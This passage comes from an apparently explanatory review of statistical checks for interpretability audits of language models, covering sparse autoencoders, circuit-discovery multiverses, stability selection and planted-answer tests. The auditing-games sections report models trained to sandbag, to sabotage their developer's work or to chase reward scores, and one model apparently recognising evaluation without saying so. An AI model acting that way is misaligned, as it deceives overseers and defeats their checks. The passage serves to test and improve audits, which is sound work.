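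The guarantee doesn't cover the labels. For the longer list, Carlson had a language model write new labels based on the survey answers. The model relabeled one of the first two discoveries, which originally had a general label about articles, as "articles linking police defunding to increased violent crime". That may describe the survey answers well, but every answer was about defunding the police, so they can't show whether the latent responds to that subject or to any mention of an article. The model labeled another latent "partial or incomplete reading of an article". Carlson suggests that participants may have seen the person as ignorant, but this interpretation depends entirely on the label.

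Carlson acknowledges that some of the latents are redundant. At least three of the 11 have labels only about articles, and three more connect defunding the police with crime. There are therefore fewer than 11 separate findings.

An analyst can test the label and the difference together by leaving the SAE out of the final step. People or a language model read new answers without knowing which group each came from, and mark whether each fits the label. The analyst then tests whether the share of answers marked as fitting differs between the groups. This is the holdout method described earlier, so the analyst corrects only for the 11 labels, with a cut-off of 0.05/11, or about 0.0045.

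This kind of test also suits HypotheSAEs (Movva and colleagues, 2025), which, according to Carlson, uses SAE latents to generate hypotheses. A latent with a poor label can still lead to a true hypothesis, because the final test is about the content of the texts. But an auditor of a language model may also need to know what the latent does. Marking prompts by hand can confirm that the model fails when the object is "the keys", but it can't show that latent 17,491 detects the word or plays any part in the failure.

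## How the analyst's settings change the result

Before searching for a circuit, an auditor has to choose a metric, an ablation method, a pruning threshold and a set of prompts. Each usually has several reasonable options. With four metrics, three ablation methods, three thresholds and five sets of prompts, there are 180 ways to analyse the same behaviour. An auditor who tries some of them and reports only the clearest result has run more tests than readers know about.

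*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) traces this problem to psychology, where Simmons and colleagues warned in 2011 that undisclosed flexibility lets an analyst present almost anything as significant. Corrections for multiple tests can't prevent this, because they depend on knowing how many tests were run. Suppose an auditor tests 24,576 latents at each of three layers, with two ways of averaging over tokens. The Bonferroni cut-off should then be 0.05/147,456, or 3.4 × 10⁻⁷. If the auditor mentions only one layer and one way of averaging, readers will accept a cut-off six times looser.

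Honest analysts can do this too. Someone who gets a muddled result with one metric may switch to another that seems more suitable, but would have kept the first if its result had been clear. Each decision is easy to defend, even though the data influenced it.

An auditor can correct for the settings they recorded. The black-box correction described earlier accounts for any search repeated in the null runs, so each null run can go through all 180 analyses and keep the best result. This takes 180 times as much compute, and it still misses any analysis the auditor tried but did not record.

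### How much depends on the settings

A search can find similar circuits across random seeds even when those circuits score poorly on some tests. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit discovery, reports results for 12 combinations of model and task. With the settings fixed, circuits from different seeds shared 80 to 92 per cent of their combined edges on average. But their scores depended on the test. Patching recovered at least 91 per cent of performance in every case, while setting the rest of the model to zero gave scores from 0.24 for Gemma-2-2B on IOI to 1.00 for Phi-2.

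Changing the search method can replace almost the whole circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports an experiment on an instruction-tuned Llama model and the Greater-Than task. Combining edge scores across prompts by their median instead of their sum, and changing the patching method, cut the overlap with a reference circuit to 8.6 per cent.

The choice of prompts also affects the result. In one comparison in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, a circuit found on ordinary two-person indirect object identification (IOI) prompts had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on prompts of that kind, while a circuit found on a variant with filler scored 0.33 on the same two-person prompts.

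Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, varied only the pruning thresholds. For each prompt, Parekh built one graph of learned features and their direct effects on one another, then pruned it in nine ways. Pairs of the resulting circuits shared, on average, about a third of their combined edges. To address this, Parekh keeps only the edges that survive all nine prunings. Some of the nine settings must prune nodes strictly and edges leniently, and others the reverse, because if each setting were simply stricter than the last, the surviving edges would be the same as the strictest circuit.

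The surviving parts do seem to matter, since copying their activations from another prompt moved the output towards that prompt's answer by 19.4 logits on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes. But Parekh acknowledges that surviving every threshold carries no guarantee about false discoveries. All nine circuits come from the same prompt, so an edge that looks strong there by chance can survive every time. The result also depends on how many settings the analyst uses. In Gemma-2-2B, the surviving edges carried more of the total influence than random ones on 37 of 50 prompts with nine settings, but on only 20 with five.

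### Preregistration and multiverse analysis

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before running the experiment. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), this lets reviewers distinguish a prediction from a hypothesis formed after seeing the results. Researchers who have tried it in other fields generally recommend it, although it can add stress and make projects longer. As of October 2025, AI publication venues didn't require it.

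*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should preregister even when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, although some researchers think this is pointless. Its reasoning is that high costs used to limit how many versions of an experiment researchers could try, and preregistration now has to supply that limit. This applies equally to circuits, since gradient methods can search for them with little compute. The paper adds that a fixed plan doesn't prevent unexpected discoveries, because researchers can still explore freely as long as they label the results as exploratory.

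A preregistered analysis is still only one of the 180. Another auditor could have registered a different one and honestly reached the opposite conclusion. Multiverse analysis addresses this by running every reasonable version and reporting all the results. *IPMAN* (2026) credits the idea to Steegen and colleagues, who proposed it in 2016 for data-processing choices. Each combination of choices is called a specification. A specification curve sorts the results from all specifications and shows which settings produced each one.

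*IPMAN* describes two ways to read the output, as a distribution of estimates or as a map of which choices matter. Scholars tend to favour the map. The distribution is easy to misread because nobody draws the specifications at random. If 90 of 100 specifications agree, that doesn't mean there is a 90 per cent chance that they are right. An analyst can also raise the share by adding near-copies of a setting that agrees.

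The work of listing and running specifications has limited the use of multiverse analysis. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) suggests giving the same data to many AI agents and treating their answers as the multiverse. In one of its examples, the agents' estimates clustered around the original human estimate. Using agents also makes it easier to search for a convenient answer, so the paper recommends that every AI-generated analysis include a specification curve and the exact prompts.

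### The Explanation Multiplicity study

Mahale preregistered an entire multiverse for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with seven choices:

| Choice | Options | Disagreement if everyone makes the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 7 (6 worked) | 70.2% |
| Threshold for circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
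| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 5 | 73.1% |

Every option came from a published implementation. Multiplying the number of options for each choice gives 23,520 specifications, but two of the ablation methods don't use corrupted prompts, which reduces the total to 18,480. One discovery objective crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840. Of those, 7,561 produced a circuit, and in the other 8,279 no circuit met the threshold.

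A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement that a company might file with a regulator. The main version identifies which layers dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and classifies the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale didn't use a language model for this step, because variation in the model's output would have been impossible to separate from variation in the circuits.

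The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of specifications, and n_c is the number that lead to statement c. Suppose ten analysts study a model, and five say "early", three say "late" and two say "middle". There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of analysts, and 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 of them agree. The flip rate is the share of pairs that disagree, which is 1 − 28/90, or 69 per cent. With nine possible statements, the rate can't go much above 89 per cent.

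Mahale's flip rate was 73.2 per cent, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their combined edges. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1 per cent of the specifications, and the next, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5 per cent. Halving or doubling all the boundaries between the size classes made little difference, with the flip rate staying between 72 and 75 per cent.

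The metric had the largest effect of the seven choices, but standardising it still left a flip rate of 59.4 per cent. The combination of ablation method and corrupted prompt explained 79 per cent of the variation in circuit size, and the metric explained less than 1 per cent, so an auditor who looked only at size would have standardised the ablation method and prompt instead. The random seed hardly affected the statements, so an auditor who tested stability only by changing the seed would have missed nearly all of the disagreement.

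Mahale's claim that the two most common statements contradict each other seems too strong, because they come from circuits of very different sizes. Mahale's counts imply that at least 2,067 of the 3,107 "early, distributed" circuits had 10,000 edges, nearly a third of the graph, while most of the "late, sparse" ones had ten. Ten edges between late heads could be the last step of the larger circuit, in which case both would be true.

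### Comparing circuits of the same size

A better comparison uses only pairs of circuits with the same number of edges. The flip rate then falls to 27 per cent, a bigger drop than from standardising any of the seven choices. This average hides a wide range, as these four of the ten sizes show:

| Edges | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
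| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

At every circuit size up to 2,000 edges, 34 to 58 per cent of pairs disagree. The average across all sizes is much lower because circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges always lead to the same statement.

Comparing the discovered circuits with random ones also tests whether the searches find anything at all. When Mahale pooled all sizes, the discovered circuits looked less stable, with a flip rate of 73 per cent against 68 per cent for random ones. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLP layers, so it always leads to the same statement. With size held fixed, the discovered circuits had the lower flip rate, at 27 per cent against 42 per cent. Most of this advantage comes from the ten-edge circuits. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the random circuits agree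 more than the discovered ones, but only because they include nearly every head and MLP layer.

The study covers one model and one task, and it has one author. When the paper appeared, Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it. The multiverse also leaves out some methods that other researchers would defend, because the software library limited the options.

The 8,279 discarded specifications are a larger concern. The threshold rule rejected 78 per cent of the specifications that used the sufficiency metric and almost none of those that used comprehensiveness. As a result, comprehensiveness specifications make up over half of the final set instead of a quarter. An auditor might also have to report that no circuit was found. If "no circuit" counts as a statement, it becomes the most common one, at 52 per cent, and the flip rate falls from 73 to 67 per cent.

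Some of the disagreement may also come from measuring different properties. Sufficiency is how well a circuit works alone, and comprehensiveness is how much damage removing it does. Two analysts who use different metrics could both be right, as long as each says which property they measured.

### Whether different circuits do the same thing

Low overlap between circuits wouldn't matter much if they all did the same job. Makou and colleagues concluded that their circuits did, since edges found with rare tokens helped almost as much with common ones. Mahale reached the opposite conclusion after checking which prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 per cent of prompts, but their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.015. Kappa is 1 if two circuits succeed on exactly the same prompts, and 0 if their successes are unrelated.

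Differences in design could explain much of this conflict. Makou and colleagues used one search method, one metric and one main ablation method, and tuned a threshold for each model. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied all these settings and included circuits that barely worked. Their accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 per cent depending on size. Circuits at 51 per cent are about as accurate as guessing between the two names, so they have no shared function for kappa to detect.

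The search methods may have contributed. Mahale used gradient methods, whereas Makou and colleagues used ACDC because it had worked much better for them. In their larger models, circuits from one gradient method kept 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for ACDC circuits of the same size. Makou and colleagues studied a different task and different models, so the gap between the methods could be smaller on IOI in GPT-2 small.

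Poor circuits can't fully explain the low kappa, which stayed below 0.05 even for the most accurate circuits. When circuits are that accurate, kappa depends on a few mistakes. Two circuits that are each right on 95 per cent of prompts, with unrelated mistakes, agree 90.5 per cent of the time but have a kappa of zero. They could work in much the same way and still fail on different prompts.

A kappa that low is still surprising, because some prompts are usually harder than others and even unrelated circuits should tend to fail on those. One possible cause is that the circuits were tested on different prompts. Mahale's seed determines which prompts the analysis samples, and the paper doesn't specify whether all circuits were tested on the same set. If each circuit had its own sample, kappa would be near zero for pairs with different seeds, which are about four fifths of all pairs, regardless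 of how the circuits behaved.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, show that very different circuits can have the same accuracy. They searched GPT-2 for IOI circuits that work with everything else set to zero, and penalised each new circuit for reusing edges from earlier ones. Two of these circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, were right on every prompt but shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of their combined edges. This is almost the same as Mahale's median. Low overlap is therefore not evidence that two circuits behave differently. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, had already warned against using overlap as a substitute for faithfulness when comparing circuits.

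Chen and colleagues go further and argue that such circuits coexist in the model's normal operation, each supporting the task independently, but their own results leave this uncertain. When they removed the first circuit, the rest of the model still contained 93 per cent of the second circuit's edges but was right on only 46 per cent of prompts. So the second circuit either depends on the few edges it shares with the first or works only when the rest of the model is switched off. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the task. The result shows what a flexible search can extract from the model, which may differ from what the intact model does.

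Mahale's data could probably settle part of the conflict if the comparison were limited to circuits that keep most of the model's accuracy, all scored on the same prompts. If kappa stayed near zero, the circuits would really differ in which prompts they can handle. The planned replication on Pythia-160m would be a good opportunity to test this, since Makou and colleagues included that model among the five they studied.

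### What a regulator could ask for

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation. As Mahale quotes it, Annex IV requires "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the system's outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. None of these passages mentions circuits, so a provider might comply without filing one. But if a provider does file a circuit as an explanation, a regulator needs to know whether another competent analyst would have produced the same one.

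Under a rule proposed by Mahale, the provider lists the reasonable settings, with a published source for each, and a fixed program that turns circuits into statements, then runs every combination of settings. The evidence is "filable" at tolerance α if at least 1 − α of the combinations produce the most common statement. Mahale considered tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent, the loosest of which requires 80 per cent agreement. The IOI circuit reached 41.1 per cent, so it fails at all three. The simplest statement meant for an affected person, which has only two possible versions, also failed, at 73 per cent.

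The rule is practical because a regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct. But a statement can pass just because the settings agree on it, even if it is false or uninformative. Random circuits with 1,000 edges would pass at every tolerance, because they all lead to the same statement. A provider could also pass by setting thresholds that return only huge circuits, or by listing many settings known to agree. It would be safer for a standards body to fix the list of settings and require that the discovered circuits agree with each other more than random circuits of the same size do.

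*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right but not comparable, because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms at any time, and where guidelines develop from what proves useful. They also propose a system that traces each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, so that if an experiment later failed, an auditor could see which claims depended on it.

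Their early guidelines include running a method on random models and repeating patching with several sets of prompts to see how much the results vary. They warn that a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong, and that nobody should rely on an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice. Mahale's rule has been tested once so far, on one small model.

### How laboratories use internal evidence

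The companies that build the largest models have less need for one definitive circuit. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms but now puts more effort into work that could help safety within 18 months. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, described a similar change there.

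Lindsey gives two practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may reveal less. Anthropic also has to investigate incidents such as cyberattacks by its models on real systems, which often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" at the time. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

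In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, on three Claude models. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. As with an SAE, training rewards only the reconstruction, so a fluent description can still be wrong. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool's descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts.

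Confirming a tool's suggestion with a different method makes the finding less dependent on the settings of any one tool. But an auditor with several methods to choose from could still pick the one that gives the desired result. The auditor should therefore name the methods in advance and report how many of the tool's suggestions those methods failed to confirm.

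## Checking with repeated runs and planted answers

An auditor can also check a search without calculating a p-value. They can repeat the search to see whether it finds the same structure, or plant a structure and count the errors the search makes.

### Retraining the sparse autoencoder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents and saw the same data in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair them one-to-one across the two SAEs, making the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

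The SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. The overlap fell when the SAEs had more latents or kept more of them active at once, and rose with longer training.

Later studies found both higher and lower rates. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. The average latent had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most latents recurred almost every time and a smaller group almost never did. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64 per cent of latents were stable with a sparsity setting of k = 64, 56 per cent with k = 128, and almost none with k = 256. There is no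 general recurrence rate for SAEs, so an auditor needs the rate for the SAE in use.

Measuring stability means training more SAEs, which an auditor working with a published one may not be able to do. In the same paper, six statistics from a single training run predicted which latents were stable, with an AUC of 0.869 at k = 64.

### Why recurrence isn't proof

A latent that disappears with a new seed may still have described structure that the model contains. Suppose a model represents compass bearings in a plane. One SAE covers the plane with three latents pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another uses 60°, 180° and 300°. Both SAEs have found the same plane, but their closest latents are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match at a cut-off of 0.7.

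Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where the unstable latents rarely recurred individually but together occupied much the same region of activation space in each run. In synthetic data with known features, SAEs also recovered the right region but not the individual features. An auditor should therefore check whether a group of latents recurs before discarding its members.

Individual unstable latents mattered less than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for their lower activity, and still did less harm to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Explanations of unstable latents also mentioned fragments of words far more often (38.9 per cent against 11.3 per cent). But unstable latents may still matter to an auditor looking for something rare, since they were active on only 0.18 per cent of tokens,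 compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Some unshared latents also have convincing labels. Paulo and Belrose found one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with an explanation score of 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE responded to pieces of longer words.

Recurrence doesn't prove that a structure is real, either, because repeating a search only rules out explanations that would change from one run to the next. A confound in the prompts stays the same across runs, as the word "keys" did in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit, and so does a bias in the method. For example, the sparsity penalty rewards every SAE for learning "Asia except India", so that latent could appear with every seed even if the model has an ordinary feature for Asia.

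### Resampling the prompts

For circuits, the natural thing to vary is the set of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard made 100 new data sets by bootstrapping, which means drawing prompts at random from the original set and allowing repeats. They ran a gradient-based search on each and compared the circuits. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases:

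| What changed | Average share of combined edges that two circuits had in common |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the same prompts | 56.1% |
| Newly generated prompts | 79.0% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 79.9% |

If two circuits are the same size, 56.1 per cent of their combined edges is about 72 per cent of the edges in each.

I wouldn't conclude much from the order of the rows, because an average over prompts should vary about as much between newly generated sets of prompts as between bootstrap samples of the same size. The paraphrase figure also leaves out one of the three tasks, subject–verb agreement.

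The individual edge scores help explain the instability. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half its mean, and with the faster gradient estimates it often exceeded the mean. A few prompts can therefore move an edge into or out of the circuit if its average score is close to the cut-off. More prompts would reduce this noise, so unstable results don't prove that the model has several equally good circuits.

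They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 80 per cent across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Overlap is useful to report, but it isn't an error rate, because a useless search that always returned the same 1,000 edges would score 100 per cent.

### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned repetition into a method with a bound on false discoveries. For latents, it would work like this:

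1. Draw half of the prompts at random.
2. Run the search on them and record which latents it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Report the latents selected in at least a share π of the runs.

If there are p candidates and the search selects q of them per run on average, the expected number of false selections is at most:

q²/((2π − 1)p)

With 24,576 latents, 200 selections per run and π = 0.9, the bound is 40,000/(0.8 × 24,576), or about 2.

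Under the method's assumptions, the search selects an irrelevant latent in one half of a random split with probability at most q/p, which is 0.8 per cent here. The halves are independent samples, so the probability that it selects the latent in both is at most (q/p)². A latent selected in 90 per cent of runs is missed in 10 per cent. Each split contains two runs, so those misses affect at most 20 per cent of splits, and the latent is selected in both halves of at least 80 per cent. For an irrelevant latent, the share of splits in which both halves select it averages at most (q/p)², so that share reaches 0.8 with probability at most (q/p)²/0.8. Summing over p latents gives the bound.

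*Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) points out that the bound applies to the expected number of false discoveries, which may be greater than one. Two false latents might be acceptable in a list of 100, but not in a list of three. An auditor who wants an FWER of 5 per cent can lower q to 31, which brings the bound just under 0.05.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of bacteria. They left six genes related to vitamin production intact and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across the samples, so any shuffled gene the search selected was a known mistake. An ordinary regression, tuned by cross-validation, included 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all from the intact six, and a version that also randomised the regression's penalties ranked all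 six ahead of every shuffled gene.

Besides independent prompts, the bound assumes that the search does no worse than random guessing, which is easy to accept. It also assumes that the irrelevant candidates are exchangeable, meaning roughly that the search is equally likely to select any of them. SAE latents are unlikely to satisfy this, because some are active on half the prompts and others on two or three. If only 1,000 irrelevant latents were active often enough to reach the top 200 by chance, each could have a 20 per cent chance of selection per run instead of 0.8 per cent, and the bound would rise from 2 to 200²/(0.8 × 1,000), or 50. Meinshausen and Bühlmann accept that real data may violate the exchangeability assumption, though the bound held up well in their own examples.

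Shah and Samworth proposed a variant in *Variable selection with error control* (2011) that always uses both halves of each split. According to *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022), the variant's bounds don't require exchangeability or a search that does better than guessing. In exchange, they limit how many candidates with a low chance of selection end up on the list, rather than how many false ones do. If most failed prompts mention money, a latent that responds to money has a high chance of selection, so the bounds don't cover it, even if it is a false discovery.

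Stability selection also needs the same list of candidates in every run. An auditor can use it when resampling prompts for one SAE or repeatedly scoring the same 32,491 edges, but not when retraining the SAE, because each new seed produces a new list of latents.

### Planting a circuit

A search can return the same wrong answer on every run, so checking whether it is right requires a case where the answer is already known. *Tracr* (2023) introduced the compiled transformers that Shi and colleagues used, which provide such cases. It compares interpretability research to building a microscope lens without ever being able to point it at a familiar shape.

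Transformers compiled from programs are not very natural test cases. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, note that most weights and activations in these models are zero, and that none of their features are in superposition. A search method tuned on such models might learn to rely on the zeros. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 new transformers with known circuits but more ordinary weights. Of these circuits, 85 came from compiled programs and one was a simplified version of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit.

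Their training method assigns each part of the circuit to a component of the new transformer. It then replaces values in both the circuit and the transformer with values from another input, as in the causal abstraction test, and penalises any difference between their outputs. An earlier version of this training did only this, so components outside the circuit could still affect the answer. The planted circuit was then only part of what the model did, and a search that correctly reported the extra components would have been marked wrong. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by also intervening on the unassigned components and penalising any change in the output.

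They compared five search methods on 16 of the models. ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing that searched for whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier tests on circuits found by people had left this difference unclear. Edge attribution patching did poorly in its basic form, but a version that averages gradients over several steps between the two inputs was competitive with ACDC. An auditor can use these results to choose a search method, though each of these models performs only one task.

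### Planting features

Researchers can test SAEs without a language model by generating activations from features they have chosen. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then tested four types of SAE under favorable settings, giving each exactly 3,200 latents and the right number active at once.

When all the features were equally common, TopK, one of the four types tested, recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only three of the 3,200 features, even though its reconstructions explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, although all four explained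 71 per cent of the variance. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common, so they mostly missed the rarer ones, which matter most to an auditor looking for rare behaviour.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses more realistic data. Its 16,384 features have unequal frequencies, and some are correlated or occur only when a more general feature is present. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, since real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Because the benchmark records when each feature is active, it can measure false alarms and misses separately instead of combining them in one score. Precision is the share of a latent's activations that are correct, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects. Allowing more latents to be active at once raised recall and lowered precision, so an auditor who wants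 fewer misses has to accept more false alarms.

The best SAEs reached an F₁ of about 0.88, which is what a latent would score if 12 per cent of its activations were wrong and it missed 12 per cent of the feature's occurrences. Ordinary probes trained on the correct labels averaged an F₁ of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. The activations therefore contained the information, but the SAEs did not separate it cleanly. An auditor who already knows which concept to look for is probably better off training a probe.

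An SAE's reconstructions can improve while its latents match the planted features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this in one type of SAE, based on matching pursuit, as they made the planted features overlap more. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same planted features to test whether other common scores rise and fall with an SAE's true quality.

### Auditing games

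A planted answer can also test the whole audit, including the people doing it. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden problem and another team tries to find it. Marks and colleagues proposed this game in 2025, using a model that secretly pursued high scores from its reward system. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found this objective.

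Auditing games that also include harmless models can measure false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, some of which hid their abilities in certain tests. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to conceal it, and mixed them with benign versions. *AuditBench* has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and uses an AI agent as the auditor.

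| Audit | Planted problems found | Benign models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, human with an agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, agent with chat only | 35.5% of runs | Not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, agent with its best tool | 58.0% of runs | Not measured |

In the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' game, the auditors cleared only one model, and it was hiding its abilities. The other team had deliberately given the benign models harmless quirks, which made them look suspicious. In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models on correct answers. This exposed the model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models to estimate detection rates.

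Treutlein and colleagues' agent, working alone, identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when summarising about 2,100 transcripts per model. A person found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A report can therefore omit a problem that the search found, because averages hide rare events.

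*AuditBench* counts a run as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses is right, even if the other nine are wrong. Its best tool had another model write many prompts for the agent. SAEs gave little benefit overall. In one example, the agent recognised a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE and only 1 of 16 without. By my calculation, Fisher's exact test gives that gap a one-sided p-value of 0.008, which is weak evidence when there are 56 models to pick an example from. It is more persuasive that the SAE's latents concerned AI governance and led the agent to ask about it. With another model, the latents concerned competitive programming problems, which was close to the hidden behaviour of cheating on coding tests, but the agent still didn't identify it.

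Researchers also need to check that a model has learned its planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models with a preregistered test. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may have had little to find.

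### When a search finds nothing

The makers of an automated auditor ask in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) how anyone can know that an audit caught everything. Planted cases give a partial answer, because they put a limit on the miss rate. If the true miss rate is r, the probability of finding all n independent planted cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest r that the result doesn't rule out at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

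| Planted cases, all found | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

So an audit that misses well over half of such saboteurs could still get Treutlein and colleagues' perfect score. By the same formula, correctly clearing two models is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 78 per cent. With 20 planted cases, one miss would raise the upper limit on the miss rate from 14 to 22 per cent.

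The cases also have to differ from one another. Running an agent 16 times on one model gives a better estimate for that model, but the 16 runs still count as one case. Human auditors can't repeat a case, because they know the answer after the first time.

To estimate how likely it is that a behaviour is absent, an auditor needs a starting probability as well as a miss rate. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a certain hidden behaviour, and the audit never gives false alarms. If the audit misses 14 per cent of such behaviours and finds nothing, the probability falls to about 1.5 per cent. If it misses 64.5 per cent, as Sheshadri and colleagues' agent did with chat alone, the probability falls only to 6.7 per cent. False alarms make a clean result less reassuring. If an audit flags harmless models more often than models with the behaviour, a clean result raises the probability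 that the behaviour is present.

The same reasoning applies to a missing latent. An auditor who searches a dictionary for a "deception" latent and finds none learns little if SAEs usually miss features that rare, or if training with a different seed might have produced one. The auditor could learn more by planting a feature of similar rarity in the activations, retraining the SAE several times, and counting how often the SAE recovers it.

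### Whether planted structures resemble natural ones

These miss rates are all for planted structures, and nobody can draw a random sample of natural ones for comparison. For circuits, Gupta and colleagues tested how closely their transformers resemble normally trained ones. On 11 tasks, they removed the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds and recorded the accuracy. Their models' results followed those of the normal models more closely than the compiled models' results did. This makes their models better stand-ins than compiled ones for small networks trained on one task, but those networks are very different from language models.

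Results with synthetic features depend heavily on the researcher's assumptions. TopK's recovery fell from 99.9 to 43 per cent when Korznikov and colleagues changed only how often the features occurred. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that recovery rates also depend on the type of SAE and the rule for matching latents to features, so there is no common rate to apply to a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know how many features a language model has or how strongly they overlap, and that real features may not all be single directions.

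They argue that their benchmark is still useful because it tests SAEs on the linear features they were designed to find, so an SAE that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. However, an SAE that does well on the benchmark may still fail on other kinds of features.

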